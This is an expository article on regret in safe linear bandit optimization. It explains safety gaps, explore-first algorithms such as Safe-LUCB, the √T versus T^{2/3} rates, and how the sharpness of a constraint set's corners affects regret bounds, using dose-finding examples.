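# How the shape of an unknown safe region affects regret in bandit optimization

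## What is the problem, and what do √T and T^{2/3} mean?

Bandit optimization is the mathematical study of repeated choice under noisy feedback. A learner picks an action, sees a result for that action only, and picks again. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), whose payout rates a gambler can learn only by playing them. In the safe version, some actions are off limits, and the learner does not know exactly which ones. It has to use the same noisy data to find the edge of the permitted region and to look for good actions inside it. Dose-finding trials have this structure, as do power grids, where operators steer demand without knowing exactly how much load will break an operating limit.

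Theorists judge a learner by how fast its total loss grows with the number of rounds, T. In some problems with a safety limit, they can guarantee growth like √T, the same as without one. In others, the known guarantees grow like T^{2/3} or faster. Much of the difference comes from the shape of the permitted region, including whether the best action leaves any slack in the constraint (the *safety gap*), how far the corners stick out beyond the part that keeps a margin from the boundary (the *sharpness*), and whether the boundary curves.

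### A dose with an unknown limit

Consider a clinic that treats T patients one after another with a mixture of two drugs. The *action* for patient t is a pair of doses x_t, on a scale where the length of x_t never exceeds 1. T is the *horizon*. Each treatment has a benefit, which is the *reward*, and a toxicity. The standard linear model makes both proportional to the doses on average:

benefit reading: y_t = θ·x_t + noise

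toxicity reading: z_t = a·x_t + noise

safety limit: a·x_t ≤ b

Here θ lists each drug's benefit per unit and a lists its toxicity per unit. The clinic knows the limit b but neither θ nor a. With d drugs instead of two, the vectors have d entries. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) gave an early statement of this model, and *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) uses it in the form above. Real dose-response curves are not straight lines, so the linear model is a first approximation, but it already contains the main difficulty.

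The clinic sees readings only for the doses it gave, which is what *bandit feedback* means. The *feasible region* is the set of dose pairs with a·x ≤ b. On a chart with one drug on each axis, a straight line cuts off the toxic combinations, and the clinic does not know where the line runs. Write x* for the best pair inside the region. The *regret* after T patients is

R_T = Σ θ·(x* − x_t), summed over t = 1, …, T.

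Regret is measured against the best safe treatment, so passing up a more effective mixture that breaks the limit adds no regret. Regret also uses average benefits, so one patient's good or bad luck doesn't affect it.

*Per-round safety* requires that, with high probability, every action the learner plays lies in the feasible region. Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026) note in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* that the limit applies to the mean toxicity of a dose, so a single noisy reading may exceed it. When the reading is a yes-or-no event, such as a severe reaction, its mean is the probability of that event, so the limit caps that probability.

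This is stricter than a cap on the total. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) explains that with a total budget, a learner can "bank" slack in cautious rounds and use it later on a risky action with a high reward. A clinic cannot run its trial that way, since ten weak doses do not make up for one overdose. The paper also distinguishes hard enforcement, which allows no violations, from soft enforcement, which allows violations as long as their total grows more slowly than T.

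Under hard enforcement, the learner must start with a *known safe action*, because there are no data before the first patient. In the clinic this is the zero dose, which has toxicity 0 and slack b. This slack allows the learner to move away from the zero dose. If the clinic also knows that the length of a is at most S, then a·x is at most S times the length of x, so every mixture x of length up to b/S is known to be safe from the start.

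### From readings to an error bar

After some patients the clinic can estimate a by least squares. It picks the vector whose predicted toxicities lie closest to the readings in squared error, with a penalty of weight λ on the vector's length so that the fit has a unique answer from the start:

V_t = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ and â_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ z_s x_s, summed over the patients s before t.

The same procedure with y in place of z gives the estimate θ̂_t. The data matrix V_t records how much dosing has gone in each direction so far.

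Putting an error bar on â_t is harder than in an ordinary regression, because each dose depends on earlier readings and so on earlier noise. Several early analyses went wrong at exactly this point. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, solved it with a concentration inequality that allows for the dependence and holds in all rounds at once. For readings with noise of scale ρ, the true a lies, with high probability and in every round, in the ellipsoid

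C_t = {v : ‖v − â_t‖_{V_t} ≤ β_t},

where ‖v‖_V means √(vᵀVv). This is the *confidence set*. Hutchinson and colleagues take the radius

β_t = ρ √(d log((1 + (t−1)/λ) / (δ/2))) + √λ S,

which makes the ellipsoids for θ and a hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, provided S also bounds the length of θ. The radius grows like √d in the dimension and barely at all in time. What shrinks the ellipsoid is the growth of V_t, and it shrinks only in directions where the learner has taken data.

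The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts the ellipsoid into an error bar for any single action x:

|x·(â_t − a)| ≤ β_t ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}, with ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} = √(xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x).

The error at x is at most β_t times the length of x, where length is measured using the inverse of the data matrix. This bound is small for mixtures like those the clinic has already given many times and large for untried ones.

Suppose there is one drug, with b = 0.6, S = 1, λ = 1, ρ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. Doses up to 0.6 are known in advance to be safe. The clinic gives 1,596 patients a dose of 0.5. Each dose adds 0.25 to V, which rises from 1 to 400, and β is about 2. The error at dose x is then 2x/√400, or 0.1x. A dose of 0.05 would have added only 0.0025 per patient, a hundredth as much, so very cautious dosing is safe but the clinic learns little from it.

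### Certainly safe and possibly safe

The *pessimistic set* contains the actions that are safe for every parameter in the confidence set. Moradipari and colleagues show that this condition reduces to a single inequality. An action x qualifies if the largest value of x·v over the ellipsoid is at most b, and that largest value is the estimate plus the error bar. Hence

pessimistic set: â_t·x + β_t ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ b

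optimistic set: â_t·x − β_t ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ b

The *optimistic set* holds the actions that are safe for at least one parameter in the ellipsoid. Whenever the ellipsoid contains the true a, the feasible region lies between the two.

In the one-drug case, suppose the estimate is â = 0.8. The pessimistic set ends where 0.9x = 0.6, at a dose of 0.667, and the optimistic set ends where 0.7x = 0.6, at 0.857. If the estimate is exact, the true limit is 0.75. After about 1,600 patients, the certified dose has risen from 0.6 to 0.667, and halving the error bar would take roughly four times as many patients. When the action is a single number between 0 and 1, the pessimistic rule takes the smallest plausible upper end of the safe interval, and *Safety by Design* (2026) implements it this way for bandits with continuous actions.

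A learner that must be safe in every round can choose only actions in the pessimistic set or actions it already knows are safe from the bound S. The best safe action may well lie outside the pessimistic set, in the band between it and the optimistic set.

### Why the errors add up to √T

Most √T guarantees in this field rest on one inequality, the *elliptical potential lemma*. In words: the error bars at the actions the learner actually plays cannot stay long, because playing an action shortens the bar there. If actions have length at most 1 and λ ≥ 1, then

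Σ ‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ √(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace the idea back at least to work on regression by Lai, Robbins and Wei in 1979. The proof tracks the determinant of V_t, which measures the total volume of information. Playing x_t multiplies the determinant by 1 + ‖x_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹}, so a longer error bar produces a larger increase. Because the actions are bounded, the logarithm of the determinant's total growth is at most d log(1 + T/(λd)). The squared error bars therefore sum to at most twice that amount, and Cauchy–Schwarz turns this into the bound above. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (2020) cites a matching lower bound of order √(T log T) in one dimension, so the logarithm is not an artefact of the proof.

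For two drugs and a million patients with λ = 1, the right-hand side is about 7,245, or 0.007 per patient.

Without a safety limit, the learner plays the action that looks best under the most favourable parameter in the confidence set for θ. That optimistic value is at least the value of x*, so the loss in round t is at most the amount by which the learner overestimated the value of its action, 2β_t ‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}. Summing over rounds bounds the regret by β_T times a term of order √(dT). Since β_T grows like √d, the regret is at most of order d√T, up to logarithms.

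When the limit is unknown, one step in this argument can fail, because the lemma covers only the actions the learner plays. If the action that looks best lies outside the pessimistic set, the learner must play a different one and may learn little about the action that looked best.

### The two rates in numbers

| Rounds T | √T | T^{2/3} | Average loss at √T | Average loss at T^{2/3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
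| 1,000 | 32 | 100 | 0.032 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 31,623 | 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 0.001 |

Both averages go to zero, so either learner ends up close to the best safe treatment, but at different speeds. The average loss falls to 0.01 after 10,000 patients at rate √T and after a million at rate T^{2/3}.

A rate of T^{2/3} is typical of *explore-first methods*, which sample known safe actions for a fixed number of rounds before trying to earn reward. Suppose the clinic gives low doses to N patients, at a loss of about 1 each, and learns the limit to within 1/√N. If every later patient gets a dose that falls short by that much, the total loss is about N + T/√N. Choosing N near T^{2/3} balances the two terms. With a million patients and N = 10,000, each term is 10,000. At rate √T, the learner needs no separate exploration phase, because the rounds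 that earn reward also supply the data.

All these figures leave out constants, and the constants can be large. For their algorithm ROFUL, Hutchinson and colleagues proved that in the linear model, with high probability,

R_T ≤ 2 (‖θ‖ + S)/b · β_T √(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))),

where S bounds the length of a. They assume that the action set contains the whole straight segment from the origin to each of its points. Put in two drugs, a million patients, θ of length 1 and the other values from the one-drug case, and the right-hand side is about 134,000. That is a ceiling and no forecast, but it is more than a hundred times √T. Halving b at least doubles it and leaves the exponent at 1/2. A T^{2/3} guarantee with a small constant can also beat a √T guarantee with a large one for a long time: if the constants are 1 and 20, the lines cross only at T = 64 million.

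### A guarantee for one algorithm and a limit on all of them

The ROFUL bound is an *upper bound* on the regret of one algorithm, and it holds for every problem that meets the assumptions. A better algorithm or a sharper proof could improve on it. Showing that a rate is unavoidable requires a *lower bound*, which states that every algorithm has at least that much regret on some problem.

A √T lower bound on regret arises because small differences are hard to detect in noisy data. Telling apart two treatments whose average benefits differ by ε takes about 1/ε² noisy readings. If ε = 1/√T, which is 0.001 for a million patients, that is about T readings, so even at the end of the trial the clinic cannot reliably say which treatment is better. In one of the two possible cases, it therefore gives the worse treatment to a constant share of patients and loses about εT = √T.

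In d dimensions, the lower bound on regret also grows with d. For linear bandits on the unit ball, *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) derives a lower bound of order d√T and notes that algorithms based on confidence ellipsoids nearly match it. The shape of the action set can change the factor multiplying √T while the power of T stays at 1/2. *On the Complexity of Bandit Linear Optimization* (2014) gives lower bounds of order √(dT) on the simplex (the set of mixtures whose parts sum to 1) and d√T on the hypercube, and existing algorithms attain both.

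These results carry over to safe bandits, even though none of them involves an unknown constraint. Zhang and colleagues argue that a safe problem whose constraints never bind is an ordinary linear bandit, so every classical learner has worst-case expected regret of at least order (d−1)√T. This bound is limited to classical learners because a lower bound holds only for a given kind of feedback. When the learner can query the source of the readings coherently on a quantum computer, Zhang and colleagues obtain regret that grows only polylogarithmically in T while every action stays safe.

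The early evidence for T^{2/3} was only an upper bound. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studied a model in which the learner gets no toxicity reading and has to infer the limit from the reward data. The paper's explore-first algorithm has regret of order √T on some problems, up to logarithmic factors, but is guaranteed only T^{2/3} on the hardest ones. The paper gave no matching lower bound and left open whether another algorithm could do better.

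## Why does it matter whether the best action lies on the unknown boundary?

With enough data in the right directions, a learner can certify any action that leaves some slack in the constraint, but it may never certify one that leaves none. In the one-drug clinic, the true limit is a dose of 0.75, and after about 1,600 patients the pessimistic set ends at 0.667. Suppose that a higher dose is always better. If the largest tablet holds 0.65, the best dose is 0.65, which the clinic can already prescribe. Its toxicity is 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52, which leaves a slack of 0.08 under the limit of 0.6. If there is no largest tablet, the best dose is 0.75 and the slack is zero. As the clinic treats more patients, the edge of the pessimistic set moves towards 0.75, but every patient still gets slightly less than the best dose.

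Amani and colleagues built their analysis around this slack at the best safe action, the *safety gap* Δ. Moradipari and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, this analysis gave the first regret guarantee for a bandit algorithm under per-round safety constraints. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) uses "safety gap" for a different quantity, the slack at the known safe action.

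When rewards are linear, there is always a best action on the edge of the feasible region, and the gap depends on which part of the edge it lies on. Some of the edge comes from the action set, which the learner knows (the tablet size), and the rest comes from the unknown constraint. If the action set is convex and the constraint rules out an action better than x*, the gap is zero. If the gap were positive, moving a little way from x* towards the better action would use up only part of the slack, so it would improve the reward while staying safe, and x* could not be the best safe action. This argument fails for a finite list of actions because the learner can't move a little way from x*, so the gap can be positive even when the constraint rules out better actions.

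### A limit the learner never measures

In this model the learner tries to keep a loss small. Playing x_t produces the reading

ℓ_t = μ·x_t + noise,

and an action x is safe if μ·Bx ≤ c. The learner knows the matrix B and the positive number c but not the vector μ.

The learner never observes μ·Bx_t, even with noise, so it has to infer the limit from the losses. This is possible because both depend on μ. But a loss reading at x gives information about μ·x, while the safety of x depends on μ·Bx. Suppose B swaps the two coordinates of an action. A thousand readings at (0.5, 0) give a good estimate of the first entry of μ but no information about the second, and the safety of (0.5, 0) depends only on the second. To learn that entry, the learner must play in another direction, where the actions may be poor.

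The algorithm of Amani and colleagues, Safe-LUCB (safe linear upper confidence bound), therefore gathers data in every direction before it tries to keep regret low. For T′ rounds it draws actions at random from the set where ‖Bx‖ ≤ c/S. Here S is a known bound on the length of μ, which guarantees that all of these actions are safe from the start. The set surrounds the origin, so the draws cover all directions. The smallest eigenvalue of the expected value of x xᵀ, written λ₋, measures the information that an average draw adds in the least-covered direction. With high probability, the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix V is at least λ + λ₋T′/2 by the end of this phase, so error bars in every direction shrink like 1/√T′.

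From round T′ + 1 on, Safe-LUCB computes a confidence set for μ and the resulting pessimistic set. It then finds the pair (x_t, μ̃_t) that minimizes v·x over all actions x in the pessimistic set and parameters v in the confidence set, and plays x_t. This is a non-convex optimization problem. Amani and colleagues also describe a variant that replaces the ellipsoidal confidence set with a larger polytope. This widens the error bars by a factor of √d, but if the action set is also a polytope, the search reduces to solving 2d quadratic programs.

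### The regret of safety

The loss in one round, relative to x*, splits into two brackets:

μ·x_t − μ·x* = (μ·x_t − μ̃_t·x_t) + (μ̃_t·x_t − μ·x*).

The left bracket is the ordinary bandit term, and the elliptical potential lemma keeps its sum at order √T.

Amani and colleagues call the right bracket the *regret of safety*. It is never positive in a linear bandit without a limit, because the learner can always choose the pair (x*, μ). The same holds here as long as x* is in the pessimistic set. If it isn't, the learner cannot choose that pair, and the bracket can be positive round after round.

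The proof bounds this bracket by moving back from x* along the straight line to the origin. Some shortened copy αx*, with α between 0 and 1, does lie in the pessimistic set. The pair the learner picks looks at least as good as (αx*, μ), so the regret of safety is at most (1 − α)|μ·x*|. Losses lie between −1 and 1, so this is at most 1 − α. Any α in that range is allowed if

α (μ·Bx* + 2β_t‖Bx*‖_{V_t⁻¹}) ≤ c.

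The error bar appears twice because the estimate can be off by one error bar and the confidence set extends another error bar beyond the estimate. Since μ·Bx* = c − Δ, the result depends on how twice the error bar compares with Δ.

### A known gap above zero

If the doubled error bar is no larger than Δ, the condition holds with α = 1. The best action is then in the pessimistic set and the regret of safety disappears. Error bars shrink like 1/√T′, so this takes about 1/Δ² exploration rounds. For actions of length at most 1, Amani and colleagues prove that

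T′ = 8‖B‖²β_T² / (λ₋Δ²)

is enough, provided it also exceeds (8/λ₋) log(d/δ). Here ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B stretches a vector. The factor β_T² makes the exploration phase grow like log T. Even that growth goes away if the learner intersects all its confidence sets so far, because x* then stays in the pessimistic set once it has entered.

After exploration the algorithm behaves like an ordinary linear bandit method. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, its regret is at most

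2T′ + 2β_T √(2d(T − T′) log(2T / (d(λ₋T′ + 2λ)))).

The first term is the number of exploration rounds times 2, the maximum loss per round. For a fixed gap Δ, the total grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. The learner must know Δ, or a positive lower bound on it, in advance to decide when to stop exploring.

### A gap of zero

With Δ = 0, the condition on α never allows α = 1 while any error remains. Each round after exploration can lose up to 2β_t‖Bx*‖_{V_t⁻¹}/c, which is of order 1/√T′. Longer exploration makes this loss smaller and never removes it. The regret bound gains a third term,

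2√2 ‖B‖β_T(T − T′) / (c√(λ₋T′ + 2λ)).

The rate comes from balancing this term against the cost of exploring. Without the constants, the total has the same form as in the earlier explore-first calculation:

T′ + T/√T′.

Its derivative, 1 − T/(2T′^{3/2}), is zero at T′ = (T/2)^{2/3}. There the later rounds lose exactly twice what exploration costs, and the total is 3(T/2)^{2/3}, or about 1.89·T^{2/3}. For a million rounds:

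| Exploration rounds T′ | Loss while exploring | Loss afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 32,623 |
| 6,300 (the optimum) | 6,300 | 12,599 | 18,899 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,162 | 103,162 |

The total is not very sensitive near the optimum, but no choice of T′ gets it down to the order of √T = 1,000. Amani and colleagues make the same trade-off with the constants left in, and choose

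T′ = (‖B‖β_T T / (c√(2λ₋)))^{2/3}.

### Where the two cases meet

For a fixed horizon, regret doesn't jump when the gap reaches zero, although the two theorems make it sound as if it does. Ignoring constants again, when T is a million, a gap of 0.1 requires 100 exploration rounds, which is small next to √T = 1,000. A gap of 0.01 requires 10,000, which equals T^{2/3}. At 0.001 the learner would have to explore for all million rounds. The two regimes therefore meet where 1/Δ² = T^{2/3}, at Δ = T^{-1/3}, which here is 0.01. If the gap is known to be smaller than this, the learner does better with the zero-gap schedule, even though x* has some slack.

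Exploration already dominates the regret once the gap Δ falls below T^{-1/4}, or about 0.03. The √T guarantee describes how regret grows with T when the gap is fixed. At a gap of 0.01, exploration takes 10,000 rounds, and √T doesn't reach that number until T = 100 million.

Constants change these thresholds substantially. In a two-dimensional example, B swaps the coordinates, c = 0.6, S = 1, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and the noise scale is 0.3. If the exploration actions are spread evenly over a circle of radius 0.6, then λ₋ = 0.18, and β_T is about 2.74 for a million rounds. The zero-gap schedule then explores for about 38,700 rounds, and its regret bound is about 250,000. A known gap of 0.1 requires about 33,000 exploration rounds, compared with 100 in the rough count, and the regret bound is about 91,000. The two schedules explore for equally long at a gap of about 0.09, nine times the rough figure.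 These regret figures are upper bounds, and actual regret may be far lower.

### When the learner does not know the gap

A learner with no information about Δ can always use the zero-gap schedule. This is safe and keeps the T^{2/3} guarantee, but it can lead to far more exploration than necessary. In the calculation without constants, if the gap is 0.1, the learner would explore for 6,300 rounds when 100 would be enough.

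GSLUCB, a generalized version of Safe-LUCB, is designed to reduce this waste by estimating the gap during exploration. It first plans to explore for as many rounds as a gap of zero would require. In each exploration round, it computes a lower confidence bound Δ_t on the gap. If Δ_t is positive, it changes the planned number of rounds to what a gap of size Δ_t would require. Exploration ends once the learner has completed the planned number of rounds. With high probability, Δ_t is below the true gap, so the learner does not stop too early. If Δ_t is below the true gap by 1/√t, for example, exploration stops after about 4/Δ² rounds, which is about 400 rounds for a gap of 0.1.

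The hard part is computing Δ_t. In principle, the learner goes through every v in the confidence set, works out which action would be best if v were the true parameter, and records the slack at that action. The smallest slack is a valid lower bound. Amani and colleagues could not solve this search in general and left it to future work, but they give a workable version for a finite list of actions. They prove no separate regret bound for GSLUCB and note only that its worst case matches the zero-gap result.

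The experiment with GSLUCB used 20 random problems, each with 15 actions in four dimensions. Five actions came from the set that is safe from the start and ten from the unit ball, and the safety gap was positive. Over 100,000 rounds, GSLUCB did much better than the zero-gap schedule and nearly as well as Safe-LUCB when Safe-LUCB was given the true gap.

A further experiment shows what happens without exploration. The action set is a square with corners at (±1, ±1), and the best action is the corner (−1, −1). The safety constraint does not affect which action is best, so a learner with full knowledge could ignore it. Safe-LUCB explored for 1,054 of its 100,000 rounds, and the pessimistic set contained the best action from the end of that phase. The values of μ, B and c in this experiment imply a gap Δ of about 3.2, so 1/Δ² is about 0.1, and the other factors in the formula account for the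 1,054 rounds. A version that skipped exploration still had not certified the corner as safe after 50,000 rounds, and its regret was much worse.

Both experiments use positive gaps, so neither tests the T^{2/3} case. A NeurIPS referee for Amani and colleagues' paper also questioned how practical the exploration lengths are. The learner has to supply bounds on μ, the actions and the noise, and the formula for T′ requires λ₋ as well.

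### Whether the slower rate is real

Amani and colleagues left open whether a better rate than T^{2/3} is possible when Δ = 0. Their bound may be loose, because after the exploration phase the proof uses only the fact that the data matrix cannot shrink. It doesn't account for anything the learner finds out about the limit in the remaining rounds. Later actions depend on earlier noise, which makes it hard to show that they cover every direction. But there may also be a real difficulty, because in this model good actions can be uninformative about their own safety, as when B swaps the coordinates.

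A zero gap alone does not force the slower rate. If the constraint is a cap on the reward, each reward reading is also a reading of the constraint, and Moradipari and colleagues note that their proof then gives √T regret even when the best action is exactly at the cap. They obtain the same rate, with no separate exploration phase, whenever the learner receives a noisy reading of the constraint. They could not extend this result to every matrix B when the learner sees only losses. The exponent 2/3 also appears outside this model. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) attributes a T^{2/3} bound to Chaudhary and Kalathil (2022), who studied costs that change over time under unknown linear constraints.

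Another way to handle a zero gap is to redefine regret. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) extends the two-phase design to smooth nonlinear rewards and constraints, with noisy readings of both. It measures regret against the best action that keeps a margin ε from the limit. That action has slack of at least ε, so for linear and polynomial constraints about 1/ε² exploration rounds are enough to certify it, up to logarithmic factors. If the true best action lies on the boundary, this regret does not include the reward lost by keeping the margin.

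## How do sharp corners enter the regret bound?

A learner that keeps a margin of 0.01 from a straight boundary can get within 0.01 of the best point on it. Near the tip of a narrow corner, the same margin can leave the learner more than ten times as far from the best point, because every point near the tip is within 0.01 of a side. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, used this observation to derive a regret bound for safe regions of almost any shape. They also wrote the ROFUL paper, but the algorithm in this one is an explore-first method.

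### A known shape and an unknown map

Suppose the clinic measures two responses to each mixture of drugs, the change in blood pressure and the change in heart rate. Medical guidelines say which combinations are acceptable, so the clinic can draw the safe region on a chart with one response on each axis. It does not know where on the chart a given mixture will put the patient. In symbols,

response reading: y_t = Θx_t + noise

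safety: Θx_t must lie in E

reward: f(Θx_t)

The unknown matrix Θ has one row for each of the n responses, and each row has length at most S. The set E and the reward function f are known. E is closed and bounded and has a nonempty interior. The function f can be nonlinear, as long as moving the response by a distance r never changes the reward by more than M·r. As before, actions have length at most 1.

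The earlier linear model is a special case. Its two responses are benefit and toxicity, the reward is the benefit, and E is the region where toxicity is at most b, with outer bounds set at values that no dose can produce. A general E also covers cases such as power networks, where the limits on flows are usually nonlinear and can be non-convex.

The learner gets a noisy reading of every response, so each round gives it direct information about the constraint, unlike in the model of Amani and colleagues.

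### The two phases

The algorithm has the same two phases as Safe-LUCB. For the first T′ rounds, the learner samples at random from the set of actions that are safe for every matrix with rows of length at most S. Hutchinson and colleagues assume that this set has an interior, so it contains a ball of some radius r around some action v. The learner can, for example, play v + (r/2)u, where u is a random direction. On average, each draw then adds at least λ₋ = r²/(4d) of information in every direction.

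After that, the learner keeps a confidence ellipsoid for each row of Θ, and the pessimistic set contains the actions whose responses lie in E for every matrix in the confidence set. As in Safe-LUCB, the learner searches over pairs of an action from the pessimistic set and a matrix from the confidence set, and plays the action from the most favourable pair. This search can be very hard for a general f. The simulation used a linear f and the polytope version of the confidence set.

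### Margin, shrunk set and sharpness

Each response has its own error bar, so the learner knows the response to an action only up to a small box. It can certify the action if the whole box fits inside E. This leads to three definitions for a closed, bounded set D and a margin Δ:

- The *shrunk set* D_Δ contains every point of D whose surrounding ball of radius Δ lies entirely in D.
- The *maximum shrinkage* H is the largest Δ for which D_Δ still contains a point.
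- The *sharpness* Sharp(Δ) is the greatest distance from a point of D to the nearest point of D_Δ.

The ball can be a ball in any norm. A round ball gives the simplest examples, but the regret bound uses a box, which is the ball of the ∞-norm. The distance in the definition of sharpness is always Euclidean.

With a round ball, a disc of radius r shrinks to radius r − Δ, so its sharpness is Δ and its maximum shrinkage is r. Shrinking a square moves each side inwards by Δ and each corner by √2·Δ.

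For a general corner, let φ be the angle between each side and the corner's bisector. A point on the bisector at distance s from the tip is s·sin φ from each side, so it has a margin of Δ when s = Δ/sin φ. The sharpness at this corner is therefore Δ/sin φ, which is √2·Δ at 45 degrees, as for the square, and about 11.5Δ at 5 degrees.

A cusp is worse than any corner. The region |y| ≤ x², for x between 0 and 1, narrows to a point at the origin, where its two sides are tangent to each other. A point on the x-axis at a small distance s from the tip is about s² from either side, so a margin of Δ requires s ≈ √Δ.

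| Region | Sharpness | At Δ = 0.01 | At Δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | Δ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Square | √2·Δ | 0.014 | 0.00014 |
| Equilateral triangle | 2Δ | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Corner with φ = 5° | about 11.5Δ | 0.115 | 0.00115 |
| Cusp \|y\| ≤ x² | about √Δ | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The cusp's sharpness is slightly lower than the 5-degree corner's at the larger margin, but almost nine times as high at the smaller one. Reducing the margin a hundredfold reduces the cusp's sharpness only tenfold, while it reduces the sharpness of every other region in the table a hundredfold.

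A disc with a line segment of length 0.5 sticking out of it is worse still. No point on the segment has any margin, so the sharpness is at least 0.5 however small Δ becomes.

Sharp(Δ) is at least Δ for every shape, because any ball of radius Δ that lies in D has its center at least Δ from every boundary point of D. The disc attains this minimum.

### Corners of polytopes

A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, written as Ax ≤ b with one row of A for each side. For polytopes in m dimensions, Hutchinson and colleagues prove that

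Sharp(Δ) ≤ √m · C · K · Δ.

C depends on the norm and equals 1 for round balls and √m for boxes. K is the largest *condition number* among all sets of m linearly independent rows of A. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, and here it measures how close the sides are to being parallel.

The proof tracks how the corners move as the polytope shrinks. The distance to a convex set is a convex function, so its maximum over a polytope occurs at a corner. The m sides that meet at that corner define a system of m linear equations, and the corner is the solution. A margin of Δ moves each side inwards, which changes the right-hand side of each equation by Δ times the size of its row. Solving the new system gives the new corner. If the sides are nearly parallel, the system's matrix is nearly singular, so a small change on the right-hand side moves the corner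 a long way.

In two dimensions, a corner with φ below 45 degrees and rows of length 1 has condition number K = cot φ. When φ is 5 degrees, K is 11.4 and the bound is 16.2Δ, compared with the exact value of 11.5Δ. At 45 degrees the bound is exact. The rows should be scaled to equal length before K is computed, because writing one side of a square as 100x ≤ 100 instead of x ≤ 1 raises K from 1 to 100 without changing the square.

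K covers all sets of m independent sides, including sides that never meet inside the polytope, which matters when a corner is blunt. Suppose we cut off the tip of the 5-degree corner where it is 0.002 wide. With a margin of 0.0001, the cut reduces the sharpness there from 0.00115 to about 0.00014. With a margin of 0.01, the learner is still about 0.10 from the cut edge, almost as far as it would be from the original tip. The region becomes too narrow for that margin well before it reaches the cut, so blunting a narrow corner only helps once the margin is smaller than the remaining width.

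### Convex sets and beyond

To go beyond polytopes, Hutchinson and colleagues call a set *polytope-sharp* if each of its points belongs to some polytope that has an interior and lies inside the set. An L-shaped region qualifies even though it is not convex. The cusp does not, because no such polytope can contain its tip, and the disc with a protruding segment fails for the same reason.

If a set is polytope-sharp, we can assign each point one polytope. A point is at least as close to the shrunk version of the whole set as to the shrunk version of its own polytope, so the argument for polytopes also applies to the whole set. The resulting bound on sharpness is again a constant times Δ, and the constant is large if some of the polytopes have narrow corners or are very small.

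This argument needs a limit on how narrow and small the chosen polytopes can become, and the definition does not include one. For example, a square with infinitely many triangular spikes along one side, where spike k has height 1/k and width e^{-k}, is polytope-sharp because every point belongs to the square or to a spike. But a margin of Δ eliminates every spike narrower than Δ, and the tallest of these has height about 1/log(1/Δ), so the sharpness of this set shrinks far more slowly than Δ.

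Convex sets don't have this problem. Hutchinson and colleagues prove that every closed, bounded convex set with an interior has sharpness at most proportional to Δ. They take a small polytope inside the set and join it to each point in turn. A fact about convex sets that Hutchinson and colleagues use in the ROFUL paper gives a shorter proof. Suppose the set contains a ball of radius r around a centre c. Move a point x a fraction s of the way towards c. By convexity, the ball of radius s·r around the new position lies in the set. Choosing s = Δ/r gives a margin of Δ after a move of length Δ·‖x − c‖/r. Hence

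Sharp(Δ) ≤ (R/r)·Δ,

where R is the distance from c to the farthest point of the set. For the disc, the square and the equilateral triangle, the ratio R/r is 1, √2 and 2, which matches the exact values.

### The regret bound, term by term

The regret bound uses the sharpness of Y, the set of safe responses that the available actions can produce, rather than the sharpness of E. The actions may not be able to produce every response in E, and the boundary of what they can produce can give Y corners that E does not have.

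The margin comes from the doubled error bar at the end of exploration,

ℓ = 2β_T / √(λ + λ₋T′/2).

The radius β_T has the same form as before, with the error probability δ split across the n responses. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, Hutchinson and colleagues prove that the regret is at most the sum of three terms:

1. exploration: 2M√n · S · T′
2. staying clear of the boundary: M(T − T′) · Sharp(ℓ)
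3. ordinary bandit learning: M · max(H, 1) · β_T · √(8nd(T − T′) log(1 + T/(dλ)))

Sharp and H are both defined for Y, with a box as the ball. The exploration phase must last at least (8/λ₋) log(d/δ) rounds, and long enough for ℓ to fall to H or below. If ℓ stays above H, the shrunk set is empty and the second term is undefined. The learner therefore needs a lower bound on H in advance.

The first and third terms arise as they did for Safe-LUCB, and the third grows like √T, up to logarithms.

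The second term corresponds to the regret of safety in the analysis of Amani and colleagues. After exploration, every matrix in the confidence set predicts a response within ℓ of the true one for every action. An action is therefore in the pessimistic set if the box of half-width ℓ around its true response lies in Y. So the learner can certify an action for every response in the shrunk set Y_ℓ. The pair it chooses looks at least as good as the point of Y_ℓ closest to the best response y*. That point is at most Sharp(ℓ) from y*, so its reward is lower by at most M·Sharp(ℓ).

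This argument requires only the distance from y* to the shrunk set. The theorem uses the largest distance from any point in Y to that set, so a region with one very narrow corner gets a poor bound even if the best response is somewhere else. If y* has a margin of at least ℓ, its distance to the shrunk set is zero and the second term disappears. When that margin is fixed and known, the proof therefore gives √T regret, as in the case of a positive safety gap.

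A worked example shows the sizes of the three terms. Suppose E is a disc of radius 0.6 around the origin, and some mixture reaches each point of it. There are two drugs, two responses and a million patients, with M = S = λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and a noise scale of 0.3. Doses of length up to 0.42 are safe from the start, and spreading the exploration doses evenly over a circle of that radius gives λ₋ = 0.09. The bound is smallest with about 35,000 exploration rounds, when the three terms are about 99,000, 191,000 and 56,000. If the reward is one of the responses and every patient gets the zero dose, the regret would be 600,000.

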